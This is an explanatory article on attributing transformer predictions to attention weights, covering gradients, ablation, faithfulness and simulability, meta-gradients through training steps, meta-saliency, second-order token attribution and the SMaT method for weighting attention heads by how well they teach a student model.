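# Meta-gradients and gradients for attributing transformer predictions to attention weights, and how far they can be trusted

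## Attention weights, gradients and what an attribution claims

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector, and revises those vectors layer by layer. It then uses them to make a prediction, such as the next token. Attention passes information between token positions. For each pair of tokens, it computes a number between 0 and 1, called the attention weight, which sets how much one token draws on the other.

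Attention weights are easy to read off and plot as a heat map, which makes them an appealing explanation of what the model did. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the transformer, listed as a side benefit that attention "could yield more interpretable models". Researchers who want something firmer than a heat map look for an attribution, a score for how much one part of the input or model contributed to a particular output, though most of the difficulty is in deciding what "contributed" means.

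### One attention head, step by step

An attention head is a single copy of the attention mechanism. It multiplies the vector x_i of each token i by three learned matrices to get a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The head uses the queries and keys only to set the attention weights, and each token passes on its value vector.

To find out how much token i should draw on token j, the head takes the dot product of i's query with j's key and scales it down:

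s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

where d is the number of entries in a key. This is the attention score, and it can be any number, positive or negative. The division by √d looks like a detail, but it has to do with gradients. If the entries of q and k were independent with mean 0 and variance 1, Vaswani and colleagues point out, their dot product would have variance d. Long vectors would then give very large scores, which they suspected of pushing the next step into a region where gradients almost vanish.

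That next step is the softmax, which turns the scores into attention weights:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

Token i's attention weights over all the tokens add up to 1, so raising one score lowers every other weight in the row. In models that generate text from left to right, the head sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

Finally, the head multiplies each value vector by its attention weight and adds the results, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j. Another learned matrix then maps this sum back to the size of the token's vector.

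Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If their value vectors are (0.1, 0), (2, 1) and (0, −1), the weighted sum is about (0.56, 0.15). The second token contributes by far the most to this sum, even though the first has a much larger weight.

### Many heads, many layers

The original transformer ran eight heads in parallel in each attention layer, with six layers to process the input and six to generate the output. Later models have many more layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the model in terms of a residual stream, a running vector at each token position that is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers so far have added to it. Heads in the same layer work independently, and each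 adds its output to the stream. A feed-forward network between attention layers transforms each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into one number (a logit) per word in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

Because everything in the stream is a sum, the logit for a given word is also a sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives it as one term per head, one per feed-forward network, and one for the initial vector. A head's direct contribution is therefore easy to isolate, but its indirect contribution is harder to isolate because whatever a head in layer 3, for example, adds to the stream also changes the queries, keys and values in every layer above it.

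A single prediction also involves a great many attention weights. BERT-base, a small language model from 2018 that much of the attention literature studies, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it computes about 2.4 million attention weights for an input of 128 tokens.

### Why a large weight proves little

As in the toy example above, a large attention weight adds little to a head's output if the value vector it multiplies is tiny. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found that this happens systematically in BERT. The model puts large weights on the separator, a token that marks the boundary between passages, but the value vectors there are short, and they tend to be shorter where the weight is larger (a rank correlation of −0.69). For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero. The vector's direction also matters. Cunningham and Muça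 Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measured how far each token's weighted value vector extends in the direction of the attention layer's output in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. For the first token in the sequence, the attention weight alone explained about 8% of the variance in that contribution. For all other tokens it explained 45%, and 83% once they multiplied it by the alignment between value vector and output. Even a long, well-aligned vector affects the prediction only if a later layer uses the direction in which it points.

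A heavily weighted token with a small value vector can still matter to the prediction. The first token in a sequence is often an attention sink, meaning that it attracts large weights whatever its content. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank its value vector towards zero, the model's predictions of text got steadily worse. They attribute this to the sink's vector pointing against those of the other tokens, which cancels a drift that many small weights would otherwise add up to. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, found a much weaker effect when they removed image patches that act as sinks in models that read both images and text. In four models these patches held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the size of the attention output, and removing them moved accuracy by at most three points. The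 two results are compatible because the edit to the image sinks sent the freed attention back to the sink in the text, whose value vectors point the same way, so the heads' outputs would be expected to change little. Shrinking the text sink itself leaves no such substitute. The Gemma-4 models were an exception, since their image sinks have value vectors of ordinary size and removing them did change the output.

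### Slopes and removals

If reading the attention weight is not enough, one can measure how the prediction responds to changes in it. The gradient does this with little computation. The derivative of an output with respect to a quantity inside the model is a local slope. It gives the rate at which the output changes when that quantity moves by a tiny amount and everything else at that point in the model stays fixed. The gradient is the list of these slopes for many quantities.

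Backpropagation computes the slopes for all 2.4 million of BERT's attention weights in one backward pass. A forward pass first runs the model and stores the intermediate results. The backward pass then works from the output towards the input, using the chain rule to multiply the known derivatives of each elementary operation. According to *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025), this takes only a small constant factor more time than running the function itself, plus the memory for the stored results.

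A slope measures how sensitive a prediction is to an attention weight, not how much the weight contributes to it. Suppose a prediction rises by 10 per unit of one attention weight, which is 0.01, and by 1 per unit of another, which is 0.6. The first weight has a much larger slope, but multiplying each slope by its weight ranks the second higher, at 0.6 against 0.1. This standard calculation is called *gradient times input*, or gradient times attention when applied to attention weights. As *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) explains, the product accounts for both the slope and how much of the feature the input contains. Gradient times attention is also convenient to interpret. *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026), a critique of one method of this kind, observes that the product has the same units as the output.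 If the model predicts a length in metres, each attention weight gets a number of metres.

Multiplying an attention weight by its gradient estimates how much the output would fall if the weight dropped to zero, assuming the slope stays constant. That assumption holds in a linear model but may not in a transformer. *Explainability in transformer-based models* (Karimi and Rezaeian, 2026), a review of the field, warns that the approximation holds only in a small neighbourhood of the actual input. Reducing a weight from 0.6 to zero is a large change, so the estimate may be inaccurate.

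The direct alternative is ablation, which means removing a part, running the model again and measuring how the output changes. Ablation requires no assumption about slopes, but the experimenter must choose what to put in place of the missing part. Ferrando and colleagues list several options, including zeros, the average value over many other inputs, and the value from one other input. Zeros are the simplest, but they can push the model into a state it never reaches in normal use, and the result may then reflect that state more than the part's role. If one attention weight is set to zero, the rest no longer sum to 1, so the experimenter must also decide whether to rescale them. Other parts of the model may also compensate for the loss, which is called self-repair, so a part that contributed to the output can appear unimportant. Ablation is also slow because each part needs its own run, whereas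 the gradient covers them all at once.

### What an attribution might claim

Someone who says that an attention weight "matters" for a prediction could mean at least three things.

An attribution to an attention weight can be a claim about sensitivity, meaning that a small change in the weight would change the output. The gradient measures this directly, and is exact for infinitesimal changes. An attribution can also be a claim about dependence, meaning that the output would have been different without the weight. This is a claim about ablation, whose effect a gradient can only approximate. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) targets dependence by training a simple model to predict, from attention weights, the effect of removing parts of the input. The weights worked well as inputs to this model, but they are an imperfect proxy because they miss the effects of interactions between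 tokens.

The remaining claim is that seeing the score helps a person or another model predict what the model being explained will do, so it concerns the audience as much as the mechanism.

One of these claims can be true of a head while another is false. Suppose two heads both copy the same name from earlier in a text, and either copy alone is enough for the right answer. Ablating one head changes nothing, and the gradient at its attention weights may also be close to zero. Yet knowing that the model copies the name from that spot would help a person considerably in predicting its next answer. Which score is right depends on the claim, and much of the dispute over attention as explanation looks easier to resolve once both sides say which claim they are making.

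### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulability

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to humans. If a sentiment classifier calls a film review positive only because the review names a popular director, a heat map that highlights the name is faithful, even if it looks odd. One that highlights "superb" instead is plausible but unfaithful.

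*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure plausibility by how much a model's highlights overlap with those of human annotators. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who could recognise the model's real reasoning would not need the explanation. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and a determined critic will always find a counterexample. The usual test of faithfulness for heat maps is erasure, which checks whether the prediction changes when the highest-scoring tokens are deleted and stays the same when the lowest-scoring ones are.

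Simulability is how well a student, human or machine, can predict a model's outputs. Suppose a student trains on some of a review classifier's predictions and then agrees with the classifier on 82 of 100 new reviews. If a student that also saw heat maps during training agrees on 88, the heat maps raised agreement by six percentage points. In *Learning to Scaffold*, Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022) use this rate of agreement on unseen examples, called simulation accuracy, to measure simulability in classification tasks.

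The details of the set-up matter here. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) gives the student explanations during training but not at test time. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also supplies them for the unseen inputs, which is an easier test and arguably a different one. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared two methods, one in which a judge reads the explanation while predicting and one in which a student learns from explanations beforehand. For attributions put into words by a template, the gains under the two methods correlated weakly or negatively.

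An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn from the highlights when to trust the model, and would do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model makes its predictions.

### Two families of methods

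Two families of methods use derivatives to score attention, and their scores are meant to support different claims. Methods in the first family train a student using an explanation, measure the student's error, and differentiate that error back through the training step to improve the explanation. Fernandes and colleagues use this approach to decide how much each attention head should count, with the aim of improving simulability. Methods in the second family take the ordinary gradient of the model's own prediction with respect to the attention weights, without a student. They usually multiply this gradient by the weights and treat the result as a measure of sensitivity or dependence.

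The term "meta-gradient" best fits the student-based methods, but it has no agreed meaning in this literature. Engstrom and colleagues use it for a gradient taken through the training of a model. In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) use it for the value vectors that a language model computes from the examples in its prompt. These vectors come from an ordinary forward pass, which involves no derivatives. Neither paper uses the term for the plain derivative of a prediction with respect to an attention weight.

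## What a meta-gradient is and how it differs from an ordinary gradient

"Meta-gradient" usually means a derivative taken through learning, although the term is also used for the value vectors of prompt examples. Unlike an ordinary gradient, which describes only the finished model, a meta-gradient also reflects part of the model's training. It measures how quickly the loss after a training step would change if we slightly changed something that shaped that step, such as the importance of one training example.

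### Differentiating through a training step

Let θ stand for the model's parameters and φ for whatever shapes the training. The inner step is one update of gradient descent on an inner loss L_in, with learning rate η:

θ' = θ − η ∇L_in(θ, φ)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. An outer loss L_out then measures how well the updated parameters θ' do, typically on other data. The meta-gradient is the derivative of L_out(θ') with respect to φ.

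Since φ affects the outer loss only through θ', the chain rule splits this derivative into two factors. One is the rate at which the outer loss changes as θ' moves, which is the ordinary gradient ∇L_out(θ'). The other is the rate at which θ' moves as φ changes. The starting point θ does not depend on φ, so only the second term of the update contributes, and differentiating it gives −η ∂²L_in/∂φ∂θ. Multiplying the two gives

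dL_out(θ')/dφ = −η (∂²L_in/∂φ∂θ) ∇L_out(θ')

The matrix in the middle holds mixed second derivatives, with a row for each entry of φ and a column for each parameter. It records how the training gradient would change if φ changed. If φ has no effect on the training gradient, the matrix is zero and so is the meta-gradient.

An example with one parameter θ shows how a meta-gradient differs from an ordinary gradient. The training loss is L_in = ½(θ − φ)², which pulls θ towards φ, and the outer loss is L_out = ½(θ' − 1)², which is lowest when θ' = 1. The starting values are θ = 0 and φ = 0.5, with η = 0.1. The training gradient is θ − φ = −0.5, so one step moves the parameter to θ' = 0.05. The outer gradient there is 0.05 − 1 = −0.95, and the mixed second derivative of the training loss is −1, so the meta-gradient is −0.1 × (−1) × (−0.95) = −0.095. Raising φ a little would therefore lower the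 outer loss, because it would pull the parameter further towards 1. The ordinary gradient of the outer loss with respect to φ, with the parameter held fixed, is 0, because φ affects the outer loss only through the training step.

The formula is intuitive when φ is a set of weights on training examples. If the inner loss is a weighted sum of the losses on individual examples, each example's row of the matrix is the gradient of the loss on that example. The meta-gradient for its weight is then −η times the dot product of that gradient with the outer gradient. If the two gradients point the same way, the meta-gradient is negative, so more weight on the example would reduce the outer loss.

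With more than one inner step, φ also affects the final parameter through the earlier steps. In the scalar case, a second step moves the parameter to 0.095. This step reduces the first step's sensitivity to φ from 0.1 to 0.09 and adds another 0.1, for a total of 0.19. The meta-gradient is then 0.19 × (0.095 − 1), or about −0.172. After very many steps, the parameter settles at φ and the meta-gradient at −0.5. The meta-gradient of φ is therefore defined only for a stated amount of training.

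### What the second derivatives cost

A model with a million parameters has a trillion second derivatives. The square matrix that holds them is called the Hessian, and for a large model it is too big to store. But computing a meta-gradient requires only the product of the Hessian and some vector v, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v. Subtracting the gradient at θ from the gradient at θ + hv, for a small h, and dividing by h approximates this product. Automatic differentiation software computes it exactly with a similar amount of computation, and handles the mixed matrix the same way.

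Memory is the harder problem, because working backwards through T inner steps requires the intermediate results of each one. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual remedy, checkpointing, which stores only the parameters and the optimiser's state at each step and recomputes the rest when the backward pass reaches that step. Computation still grows in proportion to T, so practitioners use truncation, differentiating through only a few inner steps at a time.

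Truncation can badly distort the result. In the scalar example, suppose training has run until the parameter has settled at 0.5. Differentiating through only the last step gives 0.1 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.05, a tenth of the full value. The sign is still correct in this case, which may be enough for optimisation, but an attribution should also have the right size.

Kemaev and colleagues reduce the memory needed for meta-gradients without approximating them. Standard code computes the Hessian-vector product by backpropagating through backpropagation, which requires storing the intermediate results of both a forward and a backward pass. The Hessian is symmetric because the order of differentiation does not matter, so their method, MixFlow-MG, can replace one of the two rounds of backpropagation with forward-mode differentiation, which computes derivatives alongside the original computation and does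 not need to store intermediate results. They tested it on three kinds of meta-learning problem, using language models of 57 to 306 million parameters and two, four or eight inner steps. It cut memory use by about three quarters in 80% of the configurations, and the median reduction in running time was 12%. The memory figures exclude the checkpoints, which still take up more memory as the number of steps grows.

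At the other extreme from truncation, Engstrom and colleagues differentiate through entire training runs. Their algorithm, REPLAY, avoids saving the model after every update. It keeps only a small number of checkpoints, so the memory requirement stays practical, according to *GUILD* (2026), which uses REPLAY to guide the collection of demonstrations for imitation learning. Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to models of up to 2 billion parameters to choose training data, tune the learning rate at each step, and poison a training set so that the resulting model would be less accurate.

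These metagradients (also spelled "meta-gradients") can serve as attributions to training data rather than to attention weights. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) give each training example a weight of 1 and differentiate one test loss with respect to all these weights. To predict how the loss would change if some examples were removed, they add up those examples' derivatives and flip the sign. Like gradient times attention, this multiplies a slope by the distance to zero, which here is always 1. They tested the predictions by retraining with random 1% subsets of the data removed. For a small image classifier, the predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.96, against 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model, it was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than chance.

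This agreement is much closer than one would expect from a first-order estimate in a neural network, and two conditions help explain it. Ilyas and Engstrom fix all the randomness in training, so the comparison is with a rerun of the same model. They also require training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in the data weights roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training routines are not smooth, and for those an exact derivative can be useless for prediction, so Engstrom and colleagues had to modify training routines to get useful metagradients.

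The other limitation is that one metagradient covers every training example but only one prediction. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) estimate that computing each metagradient takes about as much compute as training the model again. Differentiation is linear, so a single replay can return the metagradient of any weighted combination of predictions, and they use a limited number of well-chosen combinations to estimate the metagradients they don't compute directly. An ordinary gradient at the attention weights needs one backward pass through the trained model, which reduces the compute by a factor equal to the number of training steps.

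### Meta-saliency: one learning step before the heat map

The closest method to a meta-gradient for explaining single predictions comes from image classification. A saliency map is a heat map that scores each region of an image by its importance to a chosen class. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) were concerned that many of these maps look much the same whichever class is chosen. Their remedy, meta-saliency, updates the model with a small training step towards the chosen class before computing the map.

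They interpret a saliency map as a measure of how much each location in the image contributes to a training update. Gradient times input fits this description. If one imagines a layer that multiplies every feature by 1 and so changes nothing, each location's gradient times input is its contribution to the gradient of those multipliers. A change to the loss therefore changes the map. In place of the usual loss ℓ(θ), for one image and one class, they use the loss after an inner step of size ε:

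L(θ) = ℓ(θ − ε∇ℓ(θ))

For small ε, a Taylor expansion (which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there) gives L(θ) ≈ ℓ(θ) − ε‖∇ℓ(θ)‖². Differentiating this gives

∇L(θ) ≈ ∇ℓ(θ) − 2ε H∇ℓ(θ)

where H is the Hessian of ℓ. The last term is a Hessian-vector product, so two gradients can approximate it. Rebuffi and colleagues take one at θ and the other a distance h back along the gradient:

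H∇ℓ(θ) ≈ [∇ℓ(θ) − ∇ℓ(θ − h∇ℓ(θ))] / h

They then choose h = 2ε. The factor 2ε cancels, the two copies of ∇ℓ(θ) cancel as well, and what is left is

∇L(θ) ≈ ∇ℓ(θ − 2ε∇ℓ(θ))

In practice, one takes an ordinary training step with learning rate 2ε and computes the saliency map on the updated model. This shortcut requires one extra forward and backward pass but no second derivatives. For a loss of ½(θ − 1)², the exact gradient of L is (1 − ε)² times the original gradient, while the shortcut gives 1 − 2ε times the original. At the paper's ε of 0.001, the two differ by about one part in a million.

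The simplification depends on the inner and outer losses being the same. The second-derivative term is still there, but to this order of approximation it has the same effect as doubling the step. Meta-saliency therefore computes an ordinary gradient of a slightly different model.

Rebuffi and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet validation images, one from each class. For each image, they computed one map for the class the model ranked most likely and another for the class it ranked least likely, then correlated the two. In one example, the most likely class was a Cardigan Welsh corgi and the least likely was a black widow spider. They argue that the spider's map should be uninformative because there is no spider in the picture, so the correlation should be close to zero.

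Without the extra step, guided backpropagation and excitation backpropagation gave correlations close to 1 at every layer, so their maps hardly depended on the class. Gradient times input gave negative correlations. With the extra step, the correlations moved closer to zero for nearly all the methods.

The test shows that the maps became more specific to the class, but not that they became more faithful. A method that produced random noise for the unlikely class would also get a correlation of about zero. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the negative correlations to the network having learned to treat evidence for one class as evidence against the other. If they are right, pushing these correlations towards zero may throw away information about the model.

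Another of their checks gives a small reason for caution. It replaces the model's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, which should make a faithful map degrade. In the example they show, the gradient-times-input map degraded more slowly with meta-saliency than without it, because the inner step had already given the damaged model some information about the target class.

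They tested meta-saliency on convolutional networks (VGG16 and ResNet50), which have no attention weights. The method doesn't depend on convolution, so one could take the same step in a transformer before computing gradient times attention. It is unknown whether this would help, and the ImageNet result is only weak evidence either way.

### Second derivatives without learning

Some recent attribution methods use second derivatives or the prefix "meta" but have no learning step. Readers can easily confuse them with meta-gradients because the mathematics looks similar.

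Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, score how much each input token contributed to the next token that a language model predicts. Their Hessian contains second derivatives of the log-probability of that next token with respect to the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the start. The parameters stay fixed throughout. The score for token i is

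M_i × (β S_i + γ I_i)

M_i is a gate built from attention weights and the sizes of value vectors. It gives a token credit only if attention can carry the token's information to the position of the prediction. S_i estimates curvature by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors whose entries are +1 or −1 for token i and 0 elsewhere, then adding up the absolute values of the results for that token. I_i is an ablation that measures how far the predicted distribution shifts when token i is masked. In the experiments, β and γ are both 0.5.

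The argument for using curvature is that a gradient can be zero at a point even though a larger change would matter. For example, x² has a slope of 0 at its minimum but a second derivative of 2, so curvature helps there. But the example Pramanik and colleagues give does not support their case. They use log(1 + exp(z)) where z is very negative, a plateau where curvature does not help because the second derivative is as close to zero as the first. Both are about 0.000045 at z = −10.

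The curvature term includes only the second derivatives with respect to each token's own embedding. It omits the cross-derivatives, which would measure how one token changes the effect of another, so it captures less of the interaction between tokens than the paper suggests. The score also uses absolute values, so it cannot distinguish a token that supports the prediction from one that counts against it.

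HETA's reported results are still strong. Pramanik and colleagues compared it with nine other methods on four language models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. One of their metrics, Soft-NC, perturbs tokens according to their scores and measures how much the output changes. On a test of long-range dependencies with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, HETA scored 10.3 and the next best method 2.05. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, scored 1.87. Some of HETA's lead may come from its masking term, since masking a token and observing the output is similar to how Soft-NC tests the scores. Removing any one of HETA's three components made the results worse.

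A second result is harder to accept. Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 passages that each join an irrelevant story to a science text containing the answer to a question. They define a method's score as the share of attribution on the relevant tokens minus the share on the story. All the shares add up to 1, so the score cannot exceed 1. Yet they report scores of 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA, and several of the other methods also score above 2. Either the formula leaves out a rescaling or the numbers are wrong. In the abstract, they also refer to alignment with human annotations, but the labels came from two AI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking.

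### Attributing an attribution

*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) uses "meta" in another sense. A meta-attribution measures how much one token affects another token's attribution. It is based on removing tokens and needs no derivatives beyond any that the original attribution method uses.

With two tokens, token j's contribution to the attribution of token i is that attribution with j present minus the attribution with j masked. With more tokens, this difference depends on which of the others are present, so Baniecki and colleagues average over the possibilities using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among players according to what each adds to different coalitions. Token i is never masked. Its attribution when every other token is masked counts as its individual effect, and this plus the contributions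 of all the other tokens equals the original attribution.

Their worked example is the function x₁ + x₁x₂², which equals 5 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. Zero stands for an absent feature. Gradient times input gives x₁ a score of 5. If x₂ is absent, the score drops to 1, so the meta-attribution of x₂ on x₁ is 4 and the individual effect of x₁ is 1. For x₂, gradient times input gives 8, all of which disappears without x₁. This is correct because x₂ has no effect alone. Integrated Hessians, an earlier method that applies integrated gradients twice, gives x₂ an individual effect of about 1.8.

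Decomposing an attribution does not correct its errors. In this example, the gradient-times-input scores add up to 13, although the function's value is 5. Shapley values give scores of 3 and 2, which add up to 5, and each feature contributes 2 to the other's score.

Baniecki and colleagues built Meta-AttnLRP for language models. It builds on AttnLRP, which passes relevance scores backwards from the output to the input tokens, with special rules for attention layers. Meta-AttnLRP runs AttnLRP with different sets of prompt tokens masked and computes the meta-attributions from the results. In one prompt to Gemma 3, "embolism" raised the attribution of "pulmonary", while "pulmonary" lowered that of "embolism". A single score for each pair would not show this asymmetry. Baniecki and colleagues also checked whether the method found word pairs that people had labelled as interacting, but they describe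 the language part as a qualitative showcase of a few prompts and say that a proper comparison would have to measure faithfulness.

The evidence is better for models that match images with text. One test uses a grid of four pictures and a text that names the objects in them, and measures how much of the interaction score links each word to the right picture, where chance is 0.25. With all four objects named, attribution from attention in the model CLIP scored 0.25, and its meta-attribution version scored 0.90. Much of that gap follows from the design of the test, because a method that produces one heat map for the whole text cannot separate one word's contribution from another's. The fairer comparison is with two existing methods that also score pairs, which got 0.79 and 0.86 and took much longer to run. On the larger MetaCLIP-2, the better of those two and the meta-attribution version both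 scored 0.86.

Computing requirements limit both approaches. HETA needs more time and memory than first-order methods, and Pramanik and colleagues computed second derivatives only in the last six layers of the 70-billion-parameter model. Exact Shapley values require evaluating every combination of tokens, which Baniecki and colleagues consider feasible for fewer than 20 tokens. Longer prompts require sampling.

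### Meta-gradients and individual attention weights

Researchers who compute the derivative of a prediction with respect to a single attention weight call it a gradient, and no published work appears to call it a "meta-gradient". For example, *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) multiplies attention maps by the gradient of the loss and uses no other name for it.

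There does not seem to be a true meta-gradient for individual attention weights, probably because an attention weight is an odd candidate for φ. A learning rate or a data weight is set before the training step and shapes it, whereas a transformer computes its attention weights afresh for every input. To take a meta-gradient, one would have to make the attention weights part of what a model learns from. Fernandes and colleagues do this by training a student on attention-based explanations, but they learn one coefficient per head rather than one per attention weight.

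The closest parallel is in work on graph neural networks, which pass information between the nodes of a network along its links. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019) looks for the links that an attacker should add or remove to do the most damage to a model trained on the graph. A matrix records each possible link as 1 or 0, and the attack computes a meta-gradient for every entry by differentiating through the training. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), a review, gives the score for a pair of nodes u and v as the meta-gradient multiplied by (1 − 2A_uv), the change in the entry A_uv if the attacker flipped it. Even small changes chosen this way could make the trained model worse than one that ignores the links. Much like a matrix of attention weights, the matrix of links sets which elements draw on which. But it is part of the data and stays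 fixed during training, so the meta-gradient is well defined.

Two other papers use similar terms but measure something different. *Train-Attention* (2024) trains a second model to weight each token in a language model's training loss, and calls those weights attention. *MetaOPD* (2026) also learns token weights, for training a student model on text that the student generates. It makes a trial update to the student, measures the loss on held-out data, and differentiates back through the update, including the optimiser's arithmetic. Both score how important a token is for training, and a token that is important for training may not get a large attention weight when the model makes a prediction.

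*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) works with individual attention weights, but in the opposite direction. It treats the attention weight that a head puts on a particular earlier token as the outcome to explain, and looks for the training data responsible for it. The attention weight therefore replaces the outer loss, and the training examples replace φ.

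## Weighting attention heads by how well they teach a student model

Scaffold-Maximizing Training (SMaT), which Fernandes and colleagues developed to choose among attention heads, is the fullest use of a true meta-gradient on attention. A transformer has dozens or hundreds of heads, and each produces a different heat map of the same input. Researchers usually average all the heads, average those in the last layer, or pick the one that best matches human annotations. SMaT instead gives each head a coefficient and tunes the coefficients to make the combined heat map as useful as possible for training another model.

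### Two nested losses

The teacher is the model whose predictions need explaining. Its own training is over, and SMaT never changes it. The student is a second model that learns to copy the teacher's predictions from a small number of examples. Each model has an explainer, which turns its attention into a single heat map over the input. The student's training loss has two parts:

L_student = L_sim + β L_expl

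L_sim measures how far the student's predictions are from the teacher's, L_expl measures how far the student's heat map is from the teacher's, and β sets the balance between them. *Evaluating Explanations* had already used students of this kind to compare existing explanation methods. Fernandes and colleagues added an outer loss to improve the explanations as well. The outer loss is L_sim computed on examples outside the student's training data, without heat maps.

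Let θ be the student's parameters and φ the numbers behind the teacher's head coefficients. φ can affect the outer loss in only one way. It shapes the teacher's heat map, which pulls on the student through L_expl, and the student then predicts better or worse. For one inner step, the meta-gradient formula becomes

dL_sim(θ')/dφ = −ηβ (∂²L_expl/∂φ∂θ) ∇L_sim(θ')

The other part of the student's loss does not depend on φ, so it drops out of the mixed derivative. A head's coefficient tends to rise if giving that head more influence on the heat map would improve the student's predictions on new examples.

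Each round of training consists of three updates:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L_student(θ, φ)

θ_pilot = θ_new − η ∇L_student(θ_new, φ)

φ_new = φ − η_out dL_sim(θ_pilot)/dφ

The student first takes an ordinary step to θ_new, while its own explainer also learns. It then takes an extra "pilot" step to θ_pilot. SMaT differentiates through the pilot step to compute the outer gradient, updates φ, and discards θ_pilot. The student then continues from θ_new. Fernandes and colleagues found that the pilot step made training more stable.

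### From attention scores to a heat map

Each head has a full matrix of attention scores, with one row per query, and the explainer has to reduce it to one number per token. It does this by averaging over the L queries:

s_j = (1/L) Σ_i q_i · k_j

This equals the dot product of the average query with token j's key. The explainer then multiplies each head's averages by that head's coefficient λ_h, sums the results over all heads, and applies a softmax.

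Averaging scores before the softmax gives a different result from averaging attention weights. Suppose one query gives two tokens scores of 6 and 0, and another query gives them −2 and 0. The average scores are 2 and 0, which the softmax turns into 0.88 and 0.12. The average attention weights would be 0.56 and 0.44. Even with equal coefficients, then, SMaT's heat map can differ from the average of the heads' attention weights. It also ignores the value vectors, so a separator token with a high score would still be highlighted.

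Sparsemax computes the coefficients λ from φ by finding the set of non-negative numbers closest to φ that add up to 1. Unlike softmax, it can return exact zeros. For φ = (1.0, 0.8, 0.1), sparsemax gives (0.6, 0.4, 0), while softmax gives about (0.45, 0.37, 0.18). After training, only a small subset of heads has coefficients above zero, which makes the result easier to inspect.

A drawback of sparsemax, though, is that a head with a coefficient of zero also gets a zero gradient. Under the plain gradient descent in the paper's equations, a head that drops out can never return, because the updates to the remaining heads sum to zero and so never lower the cut-off. SMaT starts with equal coefficients, about 0.02 each in a model with 48 heads. A head therefore only has to fall 0.02 below the average to drop out permanently, and a few noisy early steps might be enough.

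### How well the students did

Fernandes and colleagues tested SMaT on three tasks. The first was classifying IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, and the teacher was a small 48-head language model trained on 25,000 reviews. The second was sorting the small pictures in CIFAR-100 into 100 classes, with a vision transformer as the teacher. The third was predicting translation quality, with a 144-head teacher. They trained five students for each condition and reported the median.

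| Task and measure | Student's examples | No heat map | Averaged attention | Gradient norm | SMaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, agreement with teacher (%) | 500 | 81.72 | 83.00 | 81.66 | 91.48 |
| | 1,000 | 83.44 | 85.72 | 82.98 | 92.56 |
| | 2,000 | 84.84 | 90.08 | 84.78 | 92.84 |
| CIFAR-100, agreement with teacher (%) | 2,250 | 81.16 | 82.53 | 80.97 | 83.09 |
| | 4,500 | 84.02 | 84.81 | 83.98 | 85.42 |
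| | 9,000 | 85.20 | 85.92 | 85.13 | 85.96 |
| Translation quality, correlation with teacher | 2,100 | 0.746 | 0.812 | 0.807 | 0.816 |
| | 4,200 | 0.772 | 0.819 | 0.854 | 0.863 |
| | 8,400 | 0.789 | 0.847 | 0.864 | 0.856 |

On IMDB with 1,000 examples, SMaT roughly halved the student's disagreement with the teacher, from 14.3% with averaged attention to 7.4%. With 500 examples, it matched what last-layer attention achieved with 2,000.

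The results on the other two tasks are less clear. On CIFAR-100, SMaT's gain over averaged attention was about 0.6 percentage points at most, and there was no gain at 9,000 examples. On translation quality, SMaT was well ahead of averaged attention only at 4,200 examples, and at 8,400 the gradient norm (the length of the gradient vector at each token) had the higher median. Fernandes and colleagues attribute that to chance in which examples the students received. This is plausible because the ranges across students overlap, but SMaT's narrow wins could then also be due to chance.

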